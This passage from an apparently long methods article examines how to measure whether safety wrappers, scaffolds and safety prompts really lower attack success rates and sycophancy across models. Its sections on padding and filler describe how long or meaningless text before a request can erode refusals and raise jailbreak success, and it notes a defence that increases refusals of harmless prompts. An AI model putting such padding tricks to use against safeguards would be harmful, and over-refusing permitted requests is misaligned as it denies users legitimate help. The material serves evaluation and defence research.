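| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All responses | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

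(Gemini's row leaves out sycophancy, because an older Gemini model had answered those items.)

On average, ReAct and the critic made so little difference that both passed a test of practical equivalence to the direct call, while map-reduce clearly lowered the score, by 7.3 points. But these averages describe few of the models well. The critic raised Llama 4's score by 3.8 points and lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by 3.9 each. Map-reduce lowered Opus's and DeepSeek's scores by about 15 points each and left Gemini's and Llama 4's roughly unchanged. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points.

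The critic's effect also varied by benchmark, which the average doesn't show. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points and sycophancy scores by 2.1, but lowered BBQ scores by 7.6. Most of the BBQ loss came from questions where the passage contains the answer. Accuracy on those fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on questions where the right answer is "unknown" rose slightly. In looking for bias, the critic probably led the models to drop answers that the text supported.

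### Opposite movements on the same questions

The sharpest disagreement between models came on sycophancy under map-reduce:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

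Map-reduce made Opus, the best model on the sycophancy test, much worse and Llama 4, the worst, much better, although the bottom row alone suggests it has no effect. Chance can't explain either change, because with about 500 questions per model, the margin of error on each is around five or six points.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. When a model splits up one of these items, it may or may not copy the user's politics or stated opinions into the sub-questions. Opus copied them in about 50% of items and Llama 4 in about 26%. Opus's final answers were safe 46% of the time when it left them out, which is close to its score on a direct call, and 19% of the time when it copied them. For Llama 4, the figures were 36% and 12%, compared with 11% on a direct call.

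Map-reduce plausibly helps a model that otherwise agrees with nearly everyone by hiding the user's opinions from the workers, unless the model passes those opinions along. But Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the items where a model copies the user's views may differ from the rest in other ways. DeepSeek copied the user's views most often, in 58% of items, yet lost only 4.2 points.

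### The scaffold that lost the answer options

Much of the damage that map-reduce did elsewhere seems to have come from a failure to pass the multiple-choice options to the workers. Gringras recorded the text that went into each call in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call, and some of the other items had no options. They appeared in only 8 of the 423 recorded worker inputs. Without the options, the workers were answering open questions, and the reducer then had to match their answers to options the workers had not been given.

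As a check, Gringras added the answer options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The share of the loss this recovered varied widely by model: 91% on Opus, 66% on DeepSeek, 63% on Mistral, 40% on GPT-5.2 and none on Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so the missing options may not account for everything it recovered.

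The same problem affects the whole study, because each scaffold is a structure plus the prompts inside it, and the measured effect comes from both together. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept a chain of four calls fixed and changed only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points on every model. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered it on all six models, by 2.3 (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral).

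A scaffold's name is even less useful for predicting its effect. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras wrote, but only 4 points with a map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a popular agent framework. The workers in the LangChain version could see the original question. The study found that one implementation of map-reduce lowered most models' scores, by very different amounts, which doesn't show that map-reduce in general makes models less safe.

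### Splitting the variation into parts

Studies often summarise such tables by how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, how much from the wrapper, and how much from the particular combination. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, give the clearest version of the calculation. For model m, wrapper w and repeated run r, write the score as

y_mwr = μ + α_m + β_w + γ_mw + ε_mwr

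- μ is the average of all scores.
- α_m is how far model m's average lies from μ.
- β_w is how far wrapper w's average lies from μ.
- γ_mw is the interaction: whatever remains of the pair's average after adding μ, α_m and β_w.
- ε_mwr is how far one run lies from the average for its pair.

To get the shares, square each term and add up the squares over all runs. If every model runs with every wrapper equally often, the four sums add up exactly to the total squared variation around μ:

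SS_total = SS_model + SS_wrapper + SS_interaction + SS_noise

With only bare and wrapped conditions, the wrapper's average effect is β_wrapped − β_bare. The γ terms measure how far each model departs from that average, so they are zero if the wrapper helps all models equally.

Opus and Llama 4 on sycophancy make a small example:

| | Direct call | Map-reduce | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
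| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Mean | 30.0 | 31.0 | 30.5 |

The model terms are +10.1 and −10.1, and the wrapper terms are −0.5 and +0.5. Without an interaction, Opus should score 30.5 + 10.1 − 0.5 = 40.1 on a direct call. It scored 49.0, so γ for that cell is +8.9. The other three cells also give 8.9, with a plus or a minus sign. Squaring and adding over the four cells gives 408 for the model, 1 for the wrapper and 317 for the interaction. The wrapper's share of the variation is therefore 0.1%, and the interaction's share is 44%. (There are no repeated runs here, so the interaction also includes noise.)

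A wrapper's own share reflects only its average effect, and opposite effects cancel in an average. The share can therefore be close to zero even when the wrapper changes both models' scores by more than 16 points.

### How a large reversal disappears into a small share

In the full study, Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variation to the choice of benchmark, 1.5% to the model, 0.5% to the scaffold and 0.5% to the interaction between model and scaffold. The last two effects may still matter, because these percentages are shares of the variation in single responses, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Single responses vary a great deal from question to question, and the factors in the table leave 77.6% of the variation unexplained.

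About 74% of all responses were safe, so the variance of a single response is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four conditions have average scores of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, and the variance of those four numbers is about 0.0009, a little under 0.5% of 0.19. So a scaffold can make one more response in 14 unsafe, as map-reduce did on average, and still account for a very small share of the variance.

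The reversal on sycophancy belongs mostly to the three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, rather than to the interaction between model and scaffold alone. It happened on one benchmark, and the same scaffold had other effects on TruthfulQA and BBQ. The three-way term accounts for only 0.8% of the variation, and the main table leaves it in the remainder. Yet for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four conditions were 47.5 points apart.

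### Agent studies measure ability, and their shares disagree

Researchers have split scores this way more often for agents, but those studies measure task completion, not safety. They are useful here mainly because they show what the shares depend on.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The analysis uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In simplified form:

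log-odds of solving a task = model ability + scaffold ability + pair term − task difficulty

Over all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, so their effects can't be separated from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core of 35 runs, in which every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. There, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Because the core has only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

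The pairing matters even though the pair share is only 5%. The pair terms in the core have a standard deviation of 0.56 in log-odds, and an increase of one standard deviation raises a 50% chance of solving a task to 64%. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Because most pairs ran only once, some of the pair term is noise or differences between versions of a scaffold with the same name.

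Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five agent programs three times each on 107 medical tasks, which let them separate out the noise. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the program for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and noise for 18%. On finding facts in long patient histories, the program and the interaction together accounted for 40%. No program was best for every model.

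They also switched off individual components of a program they had built. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 points but didn't change Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model both in a shared agent program and in one made by its developer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451 and those of the programs spanned 0.087, about a fifth as much. These figures compare average effects and don't measure how much a program's effect differs between models. The models also ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which guarantees a wide spread between them.

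A panel of similar models gives the opposite result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026) deliberately picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model with a minimal, an improved and a full agent program on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Applying the formula above to their nine average scores gives 3% for the model, 88% for the program, and 9% for the interaction and noise together.

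| Study | Models in the panel | Model | Wrapper | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, connected core | 10, varied | 81% | 14% | 5% | within interaction |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open models | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen as similar | 3% | 88% | 9% | within interaction |

Bulut's analysis and the experiment with three similar models drew their tasks from the same benchmark, so the tasks can't be the main reason for the gap between 81% and 3%. Bulut's use of the log-odds scale makes a small difference, but most of the gap must come from the choice of models and programs. Adding one very weak model to a panel raises the share of the variance explained by the model and lowers the share explained by the wrapper, even if the wrapper does exactly what it did before. A figure like "the wrapper explains 12% of the variance" therefore depends on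 the panel, and it gives buyers little idea of how the wrapper will affect the one model they use. The effect on each model, with its margin of error, is much more useful.

### Do weaker models gain more?

If the effects do differ, less safe models may gain more, as is commonly suggested. In Gringras's study, the two models with the lowest direct scores, Llama 4 and DeepSeek, were the only ones that gained from ReAct or from the critic. In the six-model Enmo test, only the two least safe models improved significantly. Gringras also found a rank correlation of −0.41 between a model's direct score on a benchmark and its change under map-reduce, meaning that higher scores tended to fall more. This pattern can arise in several ways, not all of which involve the wrapper working better on less safe models.

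One is headroom. In the follow-up experiment, Gringras ran 300 TruthfulQA questions with and without a chain that told the model to check aggressively for misconceptions:

| Model | Wrong answers, direct | Wrong answers, with chain | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 37 | 18.7 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 25 | 12.0 | 59% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49 | 30 | 6.3 | 39% |
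| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 19 | 3.0 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 9 | 4.3 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 | 20% |

The chain removed about 60% of the errors on both Llama 4 and Gemini, but Llama 4 gained more than four times as many points because it started with more errors. Opus could not have gained more than 1.7 points from any wrapper, so its small gain is almost no evidence of whether this one suits it.

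A low starting score doesn't guarantee improvement, though. With the aggressive bias check on BBQ, Mistral started with the lowest score and lost the most, while Opus started with the highest and lost the least. In the essay-marking test by Liu and colleagues, where the wrapper relied on the model's own judgement, the weakest model gained the least from tuning.

The reverse happens when the wrapper makes the decisions itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied an agent program that handles errors, removes duplicates and submits the results by fixed rules. Seven models running inside it submitted byte-for-byte identical data. When eight models had to do this work themselves, and a stricter scorer compared their data with the correct records, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

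If a wrapper brings every model to the same score c, then its effect on model m is d_m = c − (bare score), so the weakest model gains the most. The gain is real, but it comes from the wrapper replacing the model, not from making the model safer. The guardrail that steers simulated cars partly works this way.

### Noise can create the same pattern

Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 10%, and a wrapper has no effect on either. In the bare test, one scores 13% and the other 7% by chance. In the wrapped test, each should score about 10% on average. The wrapper then seems to lower the first model's ASR by 3 points and raise the second's by 3, so it seems to help the model that looked weaker in the bare test.

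In general, let the measured bare score be b̂ = b + e, where b is the true score and e is noise, and let the measured wrapped score be ŵ = w + u. The measured effect is then

d̂ = ŵ − b̂ = d + u − e

The same error e enters b̂ with a plus sign and d̂ with a minus sign. If the two errors are independent of each other and of the true scores,

Cov(b̂, d̂) = Cov(b, d) − Var(e)

The second term lowers the correlation between baseline and effect even when the true effect does not depend on the baseline. For ASR, a negative correlation means less safe models seem to benefit more from the wrapper.

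How far it pushes depends on the *reliability* of the bare scores, which *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines as the share of the differences between scores that would reappear on a rerun. Call it R. If the wrapper has the same true effect on every model, and the bare and wrapped scores are equally noisy, the expected correlation is about −√((1 − R)/2). Take a panel whose true ASRs lie around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and test each model with 100 attacks. The noise in each score also has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so R is 0.5 and the correlation comes out at about −0.5, although every model gained the same amount. (Using the same attacks in both tests reduces the problem somewhat, because part of the luck is then common to b̂ and ŵ and cancels in the difference.)

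Estimating the baseline and the effect on separate items keeps the baseline's error out of the effect, so that error can't produce a correlation between them. With 200 attacks, the bare model's score on the first 100 serves only as the baseline, and the difference between its bare and wrapped scores on the other 100 is the effect. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results makes better use of the data. Running the bare model again on the same items only partly fixes the problem, because items that were unusually hard for a model the first time will probably be hard for it again.

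Splitting the items makes each half noisier than the whole, and this noise pulls any true correlation towards zero. A standard formula corrects for this by dividing by the square roots of the reliabilities, but it fails when the reliabilities are small. *Measured or Real?* gives an example in which some estimated reliabilities fell to zero or slightly below, and the correction produced impossible correlations. With six models, it is usually better to plot the points and acknowledge that the question remains open.

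Gringras acknowledges not using a separate estimate of the baseline. Noise still probably explains little of the −0.41 correlation, because the direct scores range from 11% to above 90% and most rest on at least 500 questions. The bigger weakness is that the 23 data points come from only six models and four benchmarks. BBQ and TruthfulQA have high direct scores, and missing answer options did the most damage on those two benchmarks. That overlap could produce the correlation without any general rule about strong and weak models. Even without these problems, a p-value of 0.0495 would be weak evidence.

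### Points, proportions and odds

Whether two models gain equally can also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. *DUMB* (2023), an accuracy benchmark for Dutch language models, assumes that a one-point gain removes about 20% of the errors on one of its tasks and about 3% on another. It therefore reports relative error reduction, the share of the baseline's errors that a new system removes. For example, going from 80% to 85% correct cuts the error rate from 20% to 15%, a relative reduction of 25%.

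Odds are a third option. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio is the wrapped odds divided by the bare odds. Suppose that a safety prompt multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 0.375 on every model:

1. A model with a bare ASR of 40% has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 0.375 gives 0.25, which is an ASR of 20%.
2. A model with a bare ASR of 4% has odds of 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417. Multiplying by 0.375 gives 0.0156, which is an ASR of about 1.5%.

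| Bare ASR | Wrapped ASR | Effect in points | Share of successful attacks removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | −20 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 4% | 1.5% | −2.5 | 62% | 0.375 |

The wrapper's effect is the same for both models when measured in odds. In percentage points, the less safe model gains eight times as much, while in proportional terms the safer model gains slightly more. All three descriptions are correct, so a paper could use the same four numbers to report that less safe models benefit most, that safer models benefit most, or that there is no interaction.

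A wrapper can also have nearly the same effect on two models in percentage points but a different effect in relative terms. Map-reduce raised the share of unsafe responses by 15.5 points on Opus, from 14.8% to 30.3%, and by 15.1 points on DeepSeek, from 29.8% to 44.9%. The share roughly doubled on Opus and rose by about half on DeepSeek.

Percentage points are usually the best scale for a decision about one product because they convert directly into harmful replies per thousand attacks. For comparing models, proportional changes or odds ratios are fairer to models that were already safe, but they are unstable when counts are small. With 200 attacks, a drop from 4% to 1.5% is a drop from eight successful attacks to three, and if no attacks succeed at all, the odds ratio is undefined. It makes sense to choose the main scale before seeing the results and to report the raw counts so that readers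 can calculate the others.

A reversal, where a wrapper lowers one model's score and raises another's, appears whether the change is measured in points, proportions or odds. Map-reduce produces one on the sycophancy test, where it makes Opus worse and Llama 4 better.

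## Could the gain come from a longer prompt?

A safety prompt adds safety instructions to a model's input and also makes the input longer. If extra text on any subject, such as gardening, would lower ASR, part of the measured gain comes from the added length rather than the instructions. Comparing the bare model with the wrapped one can't separate these two effects.

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A safety prompt of two or three sentences is under 100 tokens, and even a detailed one rarely needs more than about 2,000. Much of the published evidence on the effects of length involves far longer texts.

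### How text can matter apart from its meaning

Added text has at least four features that can change a model's behaviour whatever the text is about:

- **Length.** Models often get worse at a task as the input grows, and their refusal rates can change too.
- **Position.** The same sentence can have a different effect before the request, after it, or in the system prompt, which is the slot for the builder's own instructions.
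- **Distance.** A safety instruction may have less effect when a lot of other text separates it from the harmful request.
- **Presence.** A model may behave differently with any system prompt at all than with none.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on the effect of a prompt's presence. The researchers asked five models 36 questions about protein design, five times each, and counted refusals under several system prompts. A third of the questions concerned ordinary human proteins, and the rest dangerous pathogens or toxins. The neutral prompt, about 20 tokens long, described the model as a helpful biology assistant and asked for complete answers. The restrictive prompt told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone make harmful biological agents.

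| Model | Refusals, no system prompt | Refusals, neutral prompt | Refusals, restrictive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.6% | 86.7% |

Adding the neutral prompt changed refusals by less than three points on four of the models, but it eliminated them on DeepSeek R1. Part of R1's change may be a scoring error. The neutral condition had a different set of judges from the other two conditions, and one judge in the no-prompt condition often failed to classify R1's long replies. The neutral prompt also asks for complete answers, which pushes a model towards complying, so it isn't quite neutral.

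*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) instead measured activity inside open models. It compared each layer's activity with and without a system prompt and counted the layers that differed noticeably. In 14 models, safety prompts changed 7.3% of layers on average and near-empty prompts changed 4.9%, which is not a significant difference. Prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3%, although they were slightly shorter than the safety prompts, so length doesn't explain which prompts changed the most layers. But the test queries were ordinary questions that the safety prompts didn't apply to, and a small internal change may still be enough to turn an answer into a refusal.

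### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) show that length alone can greatly change refusal rates. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks such as fraud and disinformation that agents carry out with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty. They then added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks.

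With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to half the starting rate, which would be about 40%, according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the padding approached the model's input limit, where it jumped.

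The padding also damaged the agents' abilities. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell by about two thirds. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in practice. A long prompt can therefore make an agent look safer on a harm benchmark because the agent is less able to finish tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals.

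These results don't show how large the problem is for a typical wrapper. The longest padding was a hundred times the length of a 2,000-token safety prompt. Grok's refusals began to fall only after 5,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's began to rise at either 10,000 or 50,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures). If anything, this suggests a short prompt's length matters little on these two models. The main results also come from padding placed after the task, whereas most safety prompts come before it. Performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task.

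### A safety prompt far from the attack

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested distance directly on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, against two fixed jailbreak templates. The safety prompt, about 65 words long, told the model to refuse harmful requests and help fully with safe ones. With no padding, it cut ASR from 56% to about 36%.

They then inserted text from a 1908 book on the history of the horse between the safety prompt and the attack. The benefit shrank as the inserted text grew, and eventually the model did worse with the safety prompt and filler than with the filler alone. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a model attends less to a system prompt as more text follows it. That would explain why the benefit disappeared, but not why the safety prompt became harmful, so chance or some other effect of combining the prompt with the filler may also play a part.

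The filler also changed how the bare model behaved:

| Tokens of filler before the attack | Attacks the bare model resisted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% |
| 8,192 | 52.5% |
| 16,384 | 50.6% |
| 32,768 | 45.9% |
| 65,536 | 35.9% |

Adding about 8,000 tokens of horse history made the model 7.7 points safer, and adding 65,000 made it 8.9 points less safe. The margin of error on these differences is probably six or seven points, so neither change is certain, but the drop from the highest figure to the lowest is too large to be chance. The comparison therefore needs a bare model with the same filler. Lowet and Kurzeja limited the test to these two templates because padding alone had large effects on the other jailbreaks they tried, so the table may understate the problem.

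The same study tested a second safety prompt, about 7,700 tokens long, that summarized Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. This prompt cut ASR on the same attack by 43 points. Filler of similar length cut ASR by about 8 points, so most of the 43-point drop probably came from the prompt's content. This is only a rough estimate because the filler was in a different position.

### Evidence at ordinary lengths

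There is little direct evidence on how prompt length affects safety between 100 and 2,000 tokens, and most of it suggests small effects. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes a test that lengthened the harmful material in users' requests while barely changing its meaning. On Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, harmful responses fell only slightly, and a manual check found that the drop came from confusion rather than refusal. For example, some models asked the user to stop repeating things. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, harmful responses rose considerably, but only near the models' input limits.

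A study of task performance supports the same conclusion. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which models had worked on a task over several turns and replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either written once or repeated to match the original reply's length. Across 264 conversations and five models, final scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so the extra length made almost no difference.

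Even very short additions can have large effects if the tokens are strange enough. When software runs several prompts together, it fills out the shorter ones with a special padding token, which the model should ignore. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, made models read these tokens as real input, to imitate a common programming error. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens in front of them, but with 128 its ASR was 77.5%. Ordinary prose is nothing like padding tokens, so the result is more a reason to avoid meaningless filler than an estimate of a normal prompt's effect.

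The best example of extra text producing an entire gain is from a test of accuracy rather than safety. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a very small language model trained only on French. Placing a block of French–English vocabulary before English test questions appeared to raise its scores by 5 to 9 points. Part of that gain was an error, because the runs with the vocabulary used a French answer template and the runs without it used an English one. With the same template throughout, the vocabulary raised scores by 2.33 points and a block of random, unrelated entries raised them by 2.60, so the translations themselves contributed nothing.

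### Building a placebo prompt

That block of unrelated entries is a *placebo prompt*, which matches the wrapper's text in length and position but leaves out the content that is supposed to produce the gain. A builder can make one for a safety wrapper as follows.

1. **Copy the layout.** The placebo goes in the same slot, with the same headings, tags and number of examples. If the wrapper puts text both before and after the request, so does the placebo. The answer format stays the same too, or the comparison repeats the French template error.
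2. **Replace the content with coherent text on a harmless subject.** A rule such as "if a request could help someone make a weapon, refuse briefly" might become "if a shelf could hold another box of paper, label it clearly". The text should avoid harm, rules about conduct, and requests for complete or careful answers. Random tokens and repeated words are poor choices because they can confuse models.
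3. **Match the token count under each model's own tokenizer.** A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models cut the same text differently. Providers of closed models usually report the number of input tokens with each reply, which is enough to adjust the length.
4. **Write several versions.** One placebo may have a quirk that affects a particular model. With five or six on different subjects, the builder can average them and report how much they differ.
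5. **Add a generic safety reminder as a separate arm.** This is a single sentence, such as "Please refuse harmful requests." It tests whether the wrapper's detailed content does better than the most obvious thing a builder could write.

Good examples of controlling for prompt length come mostly from studies of accuracy. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used instructions for setting up an office-supply station as the control for instructions on data analysis. The control texts ran from about 720 to 1,100 tokens, had the same format as the real ones, and matched their length to within 1% under two tokenizers. Three of the four were slightly shorter than the real texts under one tokenizer and slightly longer under the other, so a single token count doesn't suit every model. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna,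 Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that guide a model through six persuasion strategies. To check that the gains didn't come merely from a more complex prompt, the study added two generic prompts as baselines and controlled for input length.

Studies often fail to match their control text closely to the real text. Li and colleagues matched the number of words separated by spaces, not the number of tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted their random padding only to DeepSeek-V3.1's tokenizer, so the lengths for Grok are approximate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a planned comparison of real and sham attacks. Every sham was a 202-character maintenance note, but some of the real attack notes were up to 256 characters long and had different tags, and other attacks added no text. The researchers stopped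 the study before launch because these mismatches could have caused any difference between the arms.

A common shortcut is to compare a long safety prompt with "You are a helpful assistant". *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) did this with a detailed prompt for supportive refusals, which included examples and helplines. Quality scores rose from 72 to 92 out of 100. The comparison doesn't control for length, but the largest gain was in referring people to outside help, which an equally long prompt on an unrelated topic is unlikely to have produced. Such a placebo matters more when the outcome is plain refusal, because many things can change a refusal rate.

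A builder can test position separately by moving the wrapper's text without changing its wording. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes such a design for questions about images. Each instruction appears either before or after the question. The design also includes a deliberately mismatched instruction to refuse only harmful requests, although every question is harmless.

### Why a placebo may not be inert

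Unlike a sugar pill, which has no active drug in it, any text in a prompt can affect how the model responds. A page about office supplies might lead a model to act as an office assistant and refuse requests on other subjects. It could also make a harmful request look like part of ordinary office work.

Lowet and Kurzeja ran into this with a control for a different kind of defence. They trained small add-ons for the model on documents about ethical conduct, and control add-ons on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content. The controls were supposed to capture only style and format, but one type made the model 19 to 24 points safer against requests phrased in the past tense and 37 to 44 points less safe against the two fixed templates. Removing the ethical content clearly didn't make the control neutral. These add-ons change how the model computes its replies, so a placebo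 prompt will probably have smaller effects.

Some placebos are designed to have a real effect. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a warning that an agent receives when a tool returns a faulty result. The placebo was an identical warning attached to a later result that passed the check. Because both arms received the warning, comparing them tested its timing. On one model, the agent completed 12 of 57 tasks with no warning, 17 with the placebo and 16 with the real warning. On the other, it completed 14, 15 and 17. None of these differences is significant, but someone who compared only the real warning with no warning would have attributed gains of four and three tasks to the timing.

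A generic safety reminder can't serve as the placebo because it has an effect of its own. In the test by Niloy and Rahaman, a reminder cut ASR by 40 points on both models. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a published defence of this type also raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts by 8 points, from about 12% to 21%.

A placebo prompt's subject could affect the results, so it helps to test several placebos on different subjects. If the results are similar, the subject probably doesn't matter much. If the results differ, their range shows how uncertain the baseline is. Testing the placebos on harmless requests as well shows whether any of them makes the model refuse more or perform worse in general.

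### Splitting the effect

With bare, placebo and wrapper scores for the same model on the same attacks, the total effect splits into two parts:

total effect = (placebo − bare) + (wrapper − placebo)

The first part, the placebo score minus the score with no wrapper, is the effect of adding text of the wrapper's length in the same position. The second part, the wrapper score minus the placebo score, is the effect of the safety content. The two parts always add up to the total gain because the placebo score cancels, but they separate the two effects only to the extent that the placebo matches the wrapper's length and position and has no safety content of its own.

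Suppose a bare model has an ASR of 20%, the placebo brings it to 15%, and the wrapper brings it to 12%. The wrapper lowers ASR by 8 points in total, of which 5 come from the added text and 3 from its content. Crediting the safety instructions with all 8 points would make their effect look more than twice as large as it is. If a one-sentence reminder brought ASR to 13%, the rest of the wrapper's content would lower it by about one more point.

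The split has to be made separately for each model. Here is the same case with a second invented model:

| Model | Bare ASR | Placebo ASR | Wrapper ASR | Effect of added text | Effect of content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 12% | −5 | −3 | −8 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 12% | +2 | −10 | −8 |

Most of the gain on A comes from the extra text, while on B all of it comes from the content, which also offsets a small harm from the extra text. Because the totals are identical, a table of bare and wrapped scores would make the wrapper look equally effective on both models. The average content effect of −6.5 doesn't describe either model. A builder who ran the placebo only on A and assumed the same split for B would estimate B's content effect as −3 instead of −10.

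In real results too, having a prompt can have the opposite effect from the prompt's content. In the protein-design test, the restrictive prompt raised DeepSeek R1's refusals by 16 points compared with no system prompt. If we treat the neutral prompt as a rough placebo, having a prompt lowered refusals by 15 points and the restrictive content raised them by 31. On Nova Pro, almost all of the 87-point rise came from the content. The split for R1 is only an illustration, because the problems with R1's scoring and the neutral prompt's wording apply here as well.

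*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports how accurately two models made judgements with no explanation, a placebo explanation and a real one. GPT-4o's accuracy was 36.7%, 40.0% and 43.3% respectively, so half of the gain appeared with the placebo. DeepSeek-R1's was 53.3%, 51.7% and 52.5%, so neither explanation raised it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The content effect is often smaller than the total effect, so estimating it usually takes more data. With 200 attacks per arm, the difference between 15% and 12% is six successful attacks, and the margin of error is nearly seven points. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 2,200 attacks per arm, or somewhat fewer if all arms use the same attacks. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of how small models repair their own code, has a sensible rule for such cases, which is to credit the content only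 if the real text beats both the baseline and a placebo with the same structure.

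## Could the gain come from extra computation?

Placebo prompts control for added text, but many wrappers also use more computation. A system that drafts, reviews and rewrites an answer generates several times as much text as a bare model that answers once. Models often do better on hard problems when they can write more or try several times, so a wrapper that makes five calls may help only because of the extra calls, not because of its safety design. To check this, a tester needs a *compute-matched baseline*, a simpler method that gets at least as much computation as the wrapper.

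### Where wrappers spend it

Wrappers use extra computation in four main ways:

- **Extra calls.** The critic scaffold that Gringras tested makes two or three calls for each answer.
- **Repeated samples.** SmoothLLM, a well-known defence, sends the model several copies of a request with random characters changed, then takes a vote over the replies.
- **Longer reasoning.** Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A wrapper can raise the setting that controls how much they write, and a safety prompt may lengthen the reasoning without anyone intending it.
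- **A second model.** EvoSafety's auxiliary model and most output filters are examples.

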